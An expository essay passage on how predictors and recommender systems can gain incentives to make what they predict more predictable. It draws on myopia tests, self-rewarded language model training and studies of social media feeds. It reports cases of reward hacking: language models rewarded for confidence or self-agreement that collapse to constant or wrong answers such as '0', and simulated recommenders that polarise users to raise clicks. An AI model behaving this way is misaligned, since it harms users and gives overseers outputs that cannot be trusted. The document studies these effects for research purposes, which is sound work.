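In the first of two very simple tests, a predictor receives no inputs and outputs two numbers at every step. The error is the squared difference between each number and its target. Both targets are random numbers centred on 0, so 0 would be the best prediction for each if predictions had no effect on the targets. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first target will be exactly 0 at the next step.

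Suppose both targets normally have a variance of 1. A predictor that always outputs 0 for both has an average error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that outputs 0 for the first and slightly more than 0.5 for the second has an average error of about 1.25, all of it on the second target, because its predictions remove the randomness from the first target's future values. Predicting more than 0.5 increases the expected error at the current step and reduces it only at later steps, so a myopic learner, which optimises only its present score, should keep predicting 0. A learner fails the test if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second target.

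The second test uses rewards in place of predictions. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent gets 0.5 more reward now by defecting than by cooperating, whatever it did last time. But cooperating adds 1 to its next reward, so always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. The agent is set to count only its present reward. It passes if it defects, since cooperating would mean that it is pursuing the later benefit that the designers wanted to hide from it.

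Ordinary learning methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is still myopic, but the outer process compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect. Large populations often failed the tests, especially when the outer process ran frequently. The measure of performance had not changed, so changing how learners were selected was enough to reveal the incentive.

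A longer time span explains only part of this. In the second test, some populations cooperated even when the outer process made replacements after every step. The appendix gives an example of five learners that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the outer process copies it onto a second learner. At the next step, the second learner gets 0.5 because it cooperated at the previous step, but the first gets −0.5, the lowest of the five. The process then copies the second learner onto the first and the cycle repeats, so defection never spreads beyond these two.

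The researchers suspected that a correlation was responsible. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to go with good rewards even though it doesn't cause the present one. They tested this with Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. The agent had no outer process and counted only the present reward. In 3 of the 5 runs they show in detail, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Whenever defecting had the higher average, the agent defected several times in a row, and the resulting rewards of −0.5 pulled that average down again.

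The Q-learning result is weaker than those five runs suggest. In the full set of 30, which includes them, the agent failed in 10. It failed only when Krueger and colleagues chose its starting conditions by hand, giving it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and setting its first state to "cooperated last time". With other starts, it always learned to defect. But in runs where the agent failed, it kept failing when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

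A proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. In both tests, this brought results close to those of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with replacement after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news recommender

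Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. A small neural network learns to predict the click, and its predictions determine which article goes on top.

Users change according to two rules. Showing an article to a type of user always increases that type's interest in the topic. Users also become more loyal to the service in proportion to their interest in the top article, so the types that like what they see visit more often. The system can therefore raise its accuracy by predicting better, by making users' interests more concentrated, or by shifting its audience toward the types easiest to predict.

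The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared ordinary training with population-based training that selected for accurate click predictions. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost all of the audience.

Because the selected systems were also more accurate, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. Selection produced extra change only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, it produced less change than ordinary training. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive.

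The experiment tests whether selection for accuracy increases the effect of recommendations on simulated users. It can't show whether recommendations change real people, because the researchers built that effect into the simulation. Selection increased the change only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Context swapping did little to reduce the change under population-based training, and it made learning worse without that training. The researchers think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverged, so that a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another.

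Finnveden's prediction fits these results better than the claim that predictors are safe because gradient descent doesn't take the future into account. A company may train every version of a model by gradient descent on past data and still keep the version that scores best after release. Keeping that version rewards whatever raised its score, including any change in the people being predicted.

### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

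In basic training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it can't change. But when the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can make its future inputs easier to predict by writing something repetitive. Basic training doesn't reward this, but some recent methods do.

In 2025, several groups tried to improve models' reasoning without supplying correct answers, by using reinforcement learning to reward confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list the rewards that these groups used. One is the average, over all the tokens the model writes, of

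log (probability that the model gave to the token)

This is the logarithmic utility of a prediction-seeking agent, averaged over the tokens, with the model's own output as the observation. A model that always wrote the same character, and assigned it probability 1 each time, would get the highest possible score.

Rewarding low entropy can work at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that it improves reasoning without any outside supervision. A later survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that this works only if the model already gives reasonable probability to good solutions and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right.

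With further training, the trivial solution often appears. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model rewarded for low entropy learned after a few updates to produce the same character for every prompt. The paper finds self-certainty more robust and recommends it as the reward instead. Self-certainty measures how far the model is from giving every token the same probability. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs with two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero.

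*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards of this kind at first improved models that had only completed basic training, but their performance later declined. The rewards tended to harm models that had already learned to follow instructions. He et al. compared many such rewards and found that performance rose and then collapsed with all of them, with only the timing differing. They attribute this to each reward strengthening whatever the model already prefers, which helps when the preference is correct and does damage when it isn't.

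Another common reward uses a majority vote. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B, a model trained this way on science problems. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it got the full reward. Like the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, which alters the reward and leaves the image alone, the model had changed only the part of its output that determined the reward.

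Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why a model might give one answer to every problem. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, the model tries it three times, and p is the probability of one of the answers. The average push that training gives towards that answer is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so each problem on its own moves towards whichever answer starts out more likely. But problems also share parameters, such as a general tendency to answer 0. With N problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. The more problems there are, the longer the model takes to settle on an answer to each one, and the more time a small shared bias has to grow.

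In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared influence, N is the number of problems, and G shrinks as the model's initial confidence rises. If the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.62, G is about 0.53, and collapse would begin at about 500 problems when λ is 0.1 and at about 120 when λ is 0.2. If every preferred answer starts above about 0.79, the simplified model predicts no collapse for any number of problems. Ding developed the theory to explain He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, removing the shared influence prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

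These systems show that optimising a model to make something it controls predictable can lead to constant outputs that carry no information about the problem, much as the delusion box does. They don't show that training only to predict has this effect, because the designers used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model's confidence or agreement with itself, with no outside text to match. The models also had no control over which problems they received.

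### Reinforcement learning on text that the model can't change

Another group of methods uses reinforcement learning but takes the correct answers from existing text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reads the beginning of a passage, writes some reasoning, then predicts the next token. It gets a positive reward if the prediction matches the passage and zero reward if it doesn't.

*RLP* (2025) adds a reward during pretraining for reasoning before a prediction. According to He and colleagues, the reward measures how much the reasoning helps the model predict the next token of ordinary text. This is almost exactly the utility function that Ring and Orseau gave their prediction-seeking agent, and the model learns to choose outputs that earn it. But the model can't control its input, because the next token was in the passage before it began to reason, and its prediction doesn't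 become part of the text in later questions. It can therefore raise its score only by reasoning better.

He and colleagues class these as external rewards, because the text is a standard that doesn't depend on the model's own state. The contrast with rewards for confidence suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce the incentive. The model must also be able to influence whatever determines its score.

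A model trained on a fixed text can't influence its data during that training run. But later collections of text will contain passages that earlier models wrote, so each generation can affect the data for the next. This is closer to the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues describe, and it could make text more predictable even if no model aims to make it so.

### Predictors that model themselves

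Maxwell's objection that a predictor can't simulate itself endlessly now has a theoretical answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent that predicts itself and has consistent beliefs about its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that a program can query about its own behaviour without creating a contradiction.

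*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a broader theory of this kind. Its agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The paper presents this agent as a model of current AI agents built on systems that learn to predict actions and observations together.

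Such an agent meets the first condition in *Predictors as Agents*, since it knows that it is part of what it predicts. The rest of the argument doesn't follow, because an agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent at several fixed points, and consistency gives no reason to prefer the one with the lowest entropy. The agents in this theory plan for a reward that their designer specifies, so they would seek predictable observations for their own sake only if that reward were accuracy.

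The theory suggests that a system which models itself may be harder to keep myopic. An agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. In Krueger's second test, the other player is the agent's past self. An agent that reasoned this way could take its decision to cooperate as evidence that it had cooperated on the previous step, and so expect a better reward now. It would then cooperate even though it considered only the current step's reward, and would fail the test for much the same reason as the Q-learning agents did.

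## The comparison with social media feeds

Critics of social media argue that it already makes people more predictable. Social media companies use recommender systems, software that selects or ranks the items each user sees. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the solution for a system designed to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they already like. The system can then show them items they are very likely to click on.

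According to Russell, people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so the system gains by making users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, though he acknowledges that some people also contributed. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries.

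To do this, the system only has to learn which choices lead to more clicks, without understanding people. Computing's *Social media*, an article that discusses Russell's BBC Reith Lectures, quotes him as saying that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds".

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Shoshana Zuboff (2019) makes the related argument that companies which sell predictions of people's behaviour gradually learned that the surest way to predict it is to shape it.

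### How a feed corresponds to the delusion box

Russell's argument fits Ring and Orseau's model roughly as follows:

| Ring and Orseau's model | Social media feed |
|---|---|
| Agent | Recommender system |
| Action | Showing an item |
| Observation | The user's response, such as a click |
| Inner environment | The user's original interests |
| Delusion box running a constant program | The user's changed interests, which make the response predictable |

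The comparison is loose because the box replaces an observation on its way to the agent without changing the inner environment. A feed that changes someone's interests does act on the inner environment, like the agent that shot monsters to clear the area around it. The agent can also return to the identity program at any step, but a company may be unable to restore a user's earlier interests. A closer equivalent of the box would be a program that wrote false clicks into the company's records, so that the system could get a perfect score without affecting anyone.

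The box also blinds the agent that uses it. A recommender system changes its user instead, so it still receives accurate information about how the user responds, and the change harms the user rather than the system.

Russell's system is closer to the reward-seeking agent than to the prediction-seeking one, because its score depends on clicks. Making users predictable helps it only if they click more as a result.

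### What Russell's argument assumes

Russell's argument needs four premises:

- The recommender system can change users' preferences.
- Some users are easier to predict than others.
- The system gets more clicks from users it can predict.
- The training method can find this strategy and exploit it.

A feed can make people more predictable without changing what they want. Suppose someone who has always liked chess discovers a chess channel through a recommendation and then watches every new video. This person clicks more often and is easier to predict, but only because they now know the channel exists. Russell's stronger claim that the system changes preferences needs evidence from real users.

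The argument also doesn't explain why the change would be political. Russell accepts that die-hard centrists may also have articles they are likely to click on, though he finds it hard to imagine what these would be. But a keen gardener or football fan may be as predictable as an extremist. A system that maximises clicks would favour whichever interest gave the largest gain for the least effort, and we would need more evidence to conclude that this was political extremism.

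### Clicks and correct predictions

A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to the total for a system that maximises clicks. The table shows how clicks and predictability change with the probability that a user clicks on an item. The system predicts "click" or "no click", whichever is more likely.

| Click rate | Clicks per 100 items | Correct guesses per 100 items | Entropy per item |
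|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 bits |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 0.29 bits |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

Suppose a user's click rate on political items rises from 50% to 90%. Clicks and correct guesses both rise from 50 to 90 per 100 items, and the entropy of each click decision falls by more than half. A click-maximising system and a prediction-seeking agent would both gain from this change.

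When the click rate is below 50%, the aim of getting more clicks conflicts with the aim of making responses predictable. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% produces five times as many clicks but makes each response harder to predict. A prediction-seeking agent would do better to lower the rate to zero by showing items that nobody wants.

Most real feeds are in this lower range. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, viewing time or replies. Narayanan attributes the low rates to people being "just not that predictable".

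These users are extremely predictable by the right-or-wrong measure, since a system that always guessed "no engagement" would be right more than 99% of the time. But Narayanan means that it is hard to find the few posts a person will respond to. Russell's argument also works best if "predictable" refers to how easily a system can find those posts.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben would each click on one in ten randomly selected items. Ana's clicks follow no pattern that the system can find, while Ben clicks on every football item and nothing else. Ana clicks on about 10% of whatever the system shows her, but if it shows Ben only football, he clicks on everything. So the system would get more clicks by making Ana more like Ben, even if she still clicked on only one in ten random items.

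Predictability raises clicks in this example because the system chooses what to show and can predict which items Ben will click on. If it could predict only which items he would ignore, clicks would rise much less.

Platforms also measure more than clicks. According to Narayanan, Facebook has ranked posts by a weighted sum of the probabilities that a user will like them, comment on them or respond in other ways. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time. It used to maximise clicks, but changed in 2012 after misleading and sexualised thumbnails became common.

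A measure like watch time can favour a less predictable response. If a user has a 50% chance of watching a 20-minute video to the end and otherwise skips it, the expected watch time is 10 minutes. A 5-minute video with a 90% chance has an expected watch time of 4.5 minutes. A system that ranks by expected watch time would put the longer video first, even though it is much less certain that the user will watch it.

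### Whether the system would find the strategy

According to Narayanan, most recommender systems use records of past behaviour to estimate how similar users responded to similar posts, then rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them now. Like the predictors in the previous section, a model fitted to past records gets no reward for making people easier to predict later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that the algorithms manipulate people to pursue a long-term objective, so his argument applies most directly to systems that plan ahead.

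Suppose a user clicks on 60% of cooking items and 50% of political ones. Each political item they see raises their click rate on politics by one percentage point, up to 90%. A system that counts only the next click will always show cooking. If it counts clicks over the next 40 items, showing only cooking gets 24 on average and showing only politics gets 27.8. Showing only politics gets more clicks than showing only cooking over any horizon longer than 21 items.

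A system that doesn't plan can still change the user in the same way. If the click rate on politics had started at 61%, the system would have shown politics because it was already the better choice, and the rate would have risen to 90%. The system's aim would have given it no reason to cause this change.

The system's experiments could have the same effect. Narayanan notes that platforms show people new types of content to learn whether they are interested, and that this may give them new interests. In the example that starts at 50%, eleven political items would raise the click rate on politics to 61%. The system would show politics from then on, even if it had shown those eleven items only to gather information.

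Some platforms use methods that can plan. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) reports that Facebook uses reinforcement learning to change how likely people are to click on a notification. It also lists simpler methods called bandits, which LinkedIn has used to place advertisements. A standard bandit learns from the immediate result of each choice and ignores how that choice affects later ones. Apart from occasional experiments, it would keep showing cooking to the user in the example.

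Even a system that plans has to detect its effect on users, which may be small. If the click rate is 1%, an experiment needs about 160,000 recommendations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. If the rise comes weeks after the items that caused it, the system also has to identify those items. It can usually get faster and clearer gains by finding items that users already like.

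A large platform has enough data to detect small effects across many users. Narayanan argues that recommender systems are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, where they are most powerful and sometimes dangerous.

Selecting among versions of a feed can also favor those with long-term effects that the algorithm itself does not take into account, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender.

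### Companies that sell predictions

Zuboff's argument depends less on what an algorithm can discover, because the people who run a company can plan how to influence users. She traces the practice to Google, which began using people's search data to predict which advertisements they would click on. In her account, competition pushed companies to collect more data, then more varied and intimate data, and finally to intervene in people's behaviour.

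Zuboff's examples include timing a "buy" button to appear when endorphins rise at the end of a run, and shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. She concludes that companies now have to "make the future for the sake of predicting it".

However, the companies in these examples want a particular result, such as a sale or a payment. An advertiser gains little from an accurate forecast that nobody will buy its product. Zuboff says the aim is to produce behaviour that reliably leads to commercial results for the companies' customers. The incentive she describes is therefore closer to the one Russell describes than to that of a prediction-seeking agent.

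In a fictional example from Shmueli and Tafti, a platform's reward does depend on accuracy. The platform wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use the platform's app while driving. It forecasts the next week's use for a sample of drivers, then changes the notifications it sends during that week to move each driver's behaviour towards the forecast. The insurer then compares the forecasts with what happened and decides whether to buy more.

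This is much closer to Ring and Orseau's agent. The platform is doing what the agent would do if it programmed the box to output whichever observation it had predicted. Shmueli and Tafti split the platform's expected squared error into three parts, which in simpler notation are

expected error = N + (b + c)² + V

N is the variance in behaviour among similar drivers after the platform intervenes. The term b is their average behaviour without intervention minus the average forecast, and c is the average change the platform causes. V measures how much the forecast would vary if the platform had trained its model on different samples of data.

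Suppose the model forecasts 30 minutes of use for drivers who would otherwise average 20, so b is −10. Their behaviour has a variance of 25, and the platform has so much data that V is close to zero. The platform could do any of the following:

| What the platform does | N | (b + c)² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the drivers alone | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Raises average use by 10 minutes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
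| Also makes the drivers more alike | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The platform could also have removed the error of 100 by correcting its forecast to 20 minutes. Instead, it makes the forecast true by getting people to use their phones more while driving. An intervention that raised average use by more than 20 minutes without reducing the variance would leave a larger error than doing nothing.

When the model is already correct on average, changing average behaviour only adds error. The platform can then reduce its error only by making drivers more alike, which corresponds to reducing the entropy of a source the agent already models accurately.

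The insurer may get much worse forecasts than it expects. The error was 4 in the test, but it will be 125 for similar drivers if the platform doesn't influence them. The insurer also wants to avoid risky drivers, while the platform has an incentive to make people drive as dangerously as it predicted. Shmueli and Tafti doubt that the insurer could discover the scheme with ordinary randomized experiments. Each group would include drivers the platform had influenced, so the effect would cancel out in the comparison.

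The example shows what a platform could gain, but Shmueli and Tafti do not offer it as evidence that any platform has done this. They also quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried about a Facebook service that let advertisers target people by their predicted behaviour. He argued that once Facebook has made such a prediction, it has a financial interest in making the prediction come true.

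### The user as the agent

The comparison also works with the user as the agent and the feed as the delusion box. The inner environment is then everything that people post, and the feed determines which parts of it the user observes. If the feed shows only what the user already expects, the user stops learning about the rest.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) describe two effects of this kind in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. Personalised recommendations can strengthen what people already believe (an echo chamber), and repeatedly seeing similar opinions can isolate people from opposing views (a filter bubble).

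This version describes the loss of information better than Russell's, because the same person receives the altered observations and stops learning. But Ring and Orseau's agent programs the box for its own benefit, while a company programs the feed. The user influences the feed by clicking and choosing whom to follow, usually without knowing exactly how this will change it.

People's motives also differ from the agent's. A prediction-seeking agent would get full utility from seeing the same post forever, but most people would close the app. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites research showing that novelty, reward and social relevance capture attention, and argues that rapidly updating feeds exploit this. Narayanan notes that platforms mix posts from different people and on different topics, because ranking by predicted engagement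 alone could fill a feed with posts from one or a few people.

A feed can contain many new items and still present only one point of view. Suppose each item is one of 1,000 equally likely news stories, all of which support the user's political party. The user has about 10 bits of uncertainty about which story will come next, but none about which side it will take. A prediction-seeking agent would do badly on this feed, since it has to predict the whole observation. A person could enjoy the variety without ever seeing a story that challenged their opinions.

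The appeal of novelty is less of a problem for Russell's version, in which the system predicts the user's response rather than the next item. Someone who opens every breaking news alert is perfectly predictable in this sense, even when the news is surprising.

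## What studies of recommender systems show

Researchers can't observe a real user's preferences directly, so they first tested Russell's argument on simulated users, whose preferences they could set at the start and track exactly. Later evidence about real platforms comes from published ranking code, companies' own experiments and independent trials with thousands of people.

### Simulated users

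*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared a recommender system that planned ahead with one that considered only the user's next response. Each simulated user had a taste represented by an angle on a circle. At each step, the system offered some items and the user picked one. Items closer to the user's taste produced more engagement. Over time, users' tastes shifted towards those they expected the system's selections to satisfy.

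The simulation included the incentive that Russell describes. At two of the angles, users chose less randomly than at nearby angles. Given a choice between an item that matches their taste exactly and one unrelated to it, a user at one of these angles picks the matching item about 73% of the time by the researchers' formula, and a user at the other about 98%. The system can get more engagement by moving users towards these angles, because their choices there are more predictable.

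The table shows average total engagement over 1,000 runs. It also shows what the same items would have been worth to users who had kept their original tastes, and to users whose tastes had developed under random recommendations.

| Tastes used to score the items | Counts only the next response | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
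| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It had pushed users into one small region of the circle. The system that counted only the next response pushed them in the same direction, but less far.

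In the last column, the planning system's reward combined all three scores. This lowered its engagement by about 30%, but its recommendations suited the users' original tastes far better.

A real company wouldn't know how its users' tastes change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded runs of ten choices each, and used it to train and evaluate new systems. The model overestimated the combined score of the system without the penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that system well below the one with the penalty, which had a true score of 15.52. A designer could use such a model to identify the worse system before releasing it, if real users change in ways the model can learn.

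The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive to change users, and that some real settings may differ. The simulation shows that a system can learn Russell's strategy where the strategy benefits it, but can't show whether the strategy would benefit a system on a real platform.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a system that recommended political posts. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing right-wing posts made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

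Showing this user only left-wing posts would produce 12 clicks on average. The system could instead show right-wing posts until the user's click rate on left-wing posts rises to 75%, then switch to left-wing posts. Even if this takes 16 right-wing posts, the average total is slightly higher, at 16 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.75 = 12.1 clicks.

The system learned a strategy of this kind using Q-learning. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed posts that the user, now more partisan, was likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and with several types of user that were absent from its training. Its recommendations could not polarise the centrist user, so it followed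 that user's existing preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering", and distinguish it from tampering with a reward function. The reward for a click stays the same, but the user becomes more likely to click. This makes user tampering harder to prevent. One proposed remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. But if someone develops an interest in politics on their own, a system using that outdated model would keep showing them too little political content.

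The users in both simulations keep responding to whatever the system shows them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh instead modelled users who adjust how much they engage with recommendations. They found that, under some conditions, these users can stop recommendations from directly affecting their opinions in the long run, and prefer to do so even though they consume less content. A system that tries to change its users may therefore lose some of their engagement.

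### How far ahead real feeds look

X, formerly Twitter, scores each post by adding up the user's probable reactions to it. According to the description that X (2026) published with its ranking code, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or blocking its author. The score is

score = Σ weight × probability of the action

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The sum has no term for whether the user will return tomorrow or respond more strongly to later posts. The term closest to a long-term effect is the probability that the user will follow the author, since following changes what the user sees later. X first released this version in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), but the additive formula is older. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) traces it to the code that X released in 2023.

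Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced each decision behind the finished feed back to its source in the code X released in 2025. They found 13 places where the running system depends on something X did not publish. One was the set of 30 ranking weights, which all appear in the code as 0 because X sets the real values elsewhere. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. Even a formula that counts only immediate reactions could serve a longer-term aim if the company chose the weights by testing which ones brought people back.

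In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, where users save images called Pins, added predictions of later engagement to its ranking models. The researchers wanted to reward recommendations that kept users returning to Pinterest, but returns are delayed and hard to attribute to a particular recommendation. They therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later returns, such as saving Pins or following a chain of related ones.

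One of the new rewards adds up the valuable actions that follow a recommendation:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after that, and so on. The discount γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of actions further from the recommendation. For example, if γ were 0.9 and each save had a value of 1, saves at the first and third steps would give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The ranking score combines this kind of prediction with the usual predictions of immediate engagement.

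The models learn these predictions from records of what users did, without reinforcement learning. Unlike the simulated systems, they don't plan a sequence of recommendations. However, a Pin gets credit for the engagement that follows it whatever the cause, which could be that the Pin changed the user's interests. Pinterest's method is therefore somewhere between counting the next click and planning ahead.

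In an experiment on Pinterest's home page, rewards for deeper engagement increased successful visits by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. Another reward penalised Pins that users opened and closed almost at once. The first version of this penalty improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty for those users, and a month-long test of the new version showed better results for both less active and more active users. Pinterest's choice between the two versions was the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

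A third reward favoured Pins outside a user's established interests. It doubled the weight of such Pins in training when the user had engaged with them, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest's analysis had found that deep engagement with varied topics predicted more activity later, while brief contact with many topics predicted less. Pinterest therefore had a reason to broaden people's interests when it optimised over a longer horizon. A prediction-seeking agent would not share that reason, because people's responses to unfamiliar topics are harder to predict.

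### Whether feeds change what people want or believe

A recommender system can prolong a brief change in people's behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign increased engagement while it ran and after it ended. The paper attributes the lasting effect to the recommender system, which learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed which categories of content it showed them.

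The system may simply have learned about interests its users already had, so this result doesn't prove that the campaign changed anyone's preferences. The paper suggests that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover such interests.

The clearest evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran independently of the company and reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had already been using the algorithmic feed.

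The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
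| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with, their hostility towards the other party or their satisfaction with life.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to changes in whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and people exposed to it began to follow conservative activists. If they later switched to the chronological feed, they still saw posts from those accounts. Turning off an algorithm may therefore not undo its earlier effects.

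This supports Russell's premise that a feed can change its users, but not his account of how it changes them. He expects a feed to push people towards whichever extreme makes them easier to predict. X's algorithm moved average opinion in a conservative direction and left hostility between the parties unchanged. The effect on views of the Trump investigations fits his account best, because it appeared strongest among Trump's more loyal supporters. The experiment didn't test whether users' clicks became easier to predict.

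Other experiments have produced mixed results. In one described by Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in people's feeds on X. This affected how people felt about that party. In a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. In a related study, which Li and Gao cite, Facebook users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, and their attitudes also did not measurably change.

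The study of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram tested the effect of switching the algorithm off, which didn't change attitudes there or on X. The study therefore can't rule out that people's first months or years with the algorithm affected their attitudes, but it doesn't provide evidence that they did, and the platforms may differ.

### Whether users become more predictable

A direct test of Russell's claim would measure whether a user's responses become easier to predict over time. Studies of how feeds concentrate attention come close to such a test. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same real users, with data from before the platform became X. The algorithmic feed concentrated exposure on fewer accounts, largely because it showed far more posts from Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

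*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what people would do without algorithmic selection. With a chronological feed, the average user would repost 1.5 fewer posts, although engagement rose in about a third of the simulated runs. People would also spread their reposts more evenly over the accounts they already followed, whereas the algorithmic feed concentrates reposts on accounts that similar users favour.

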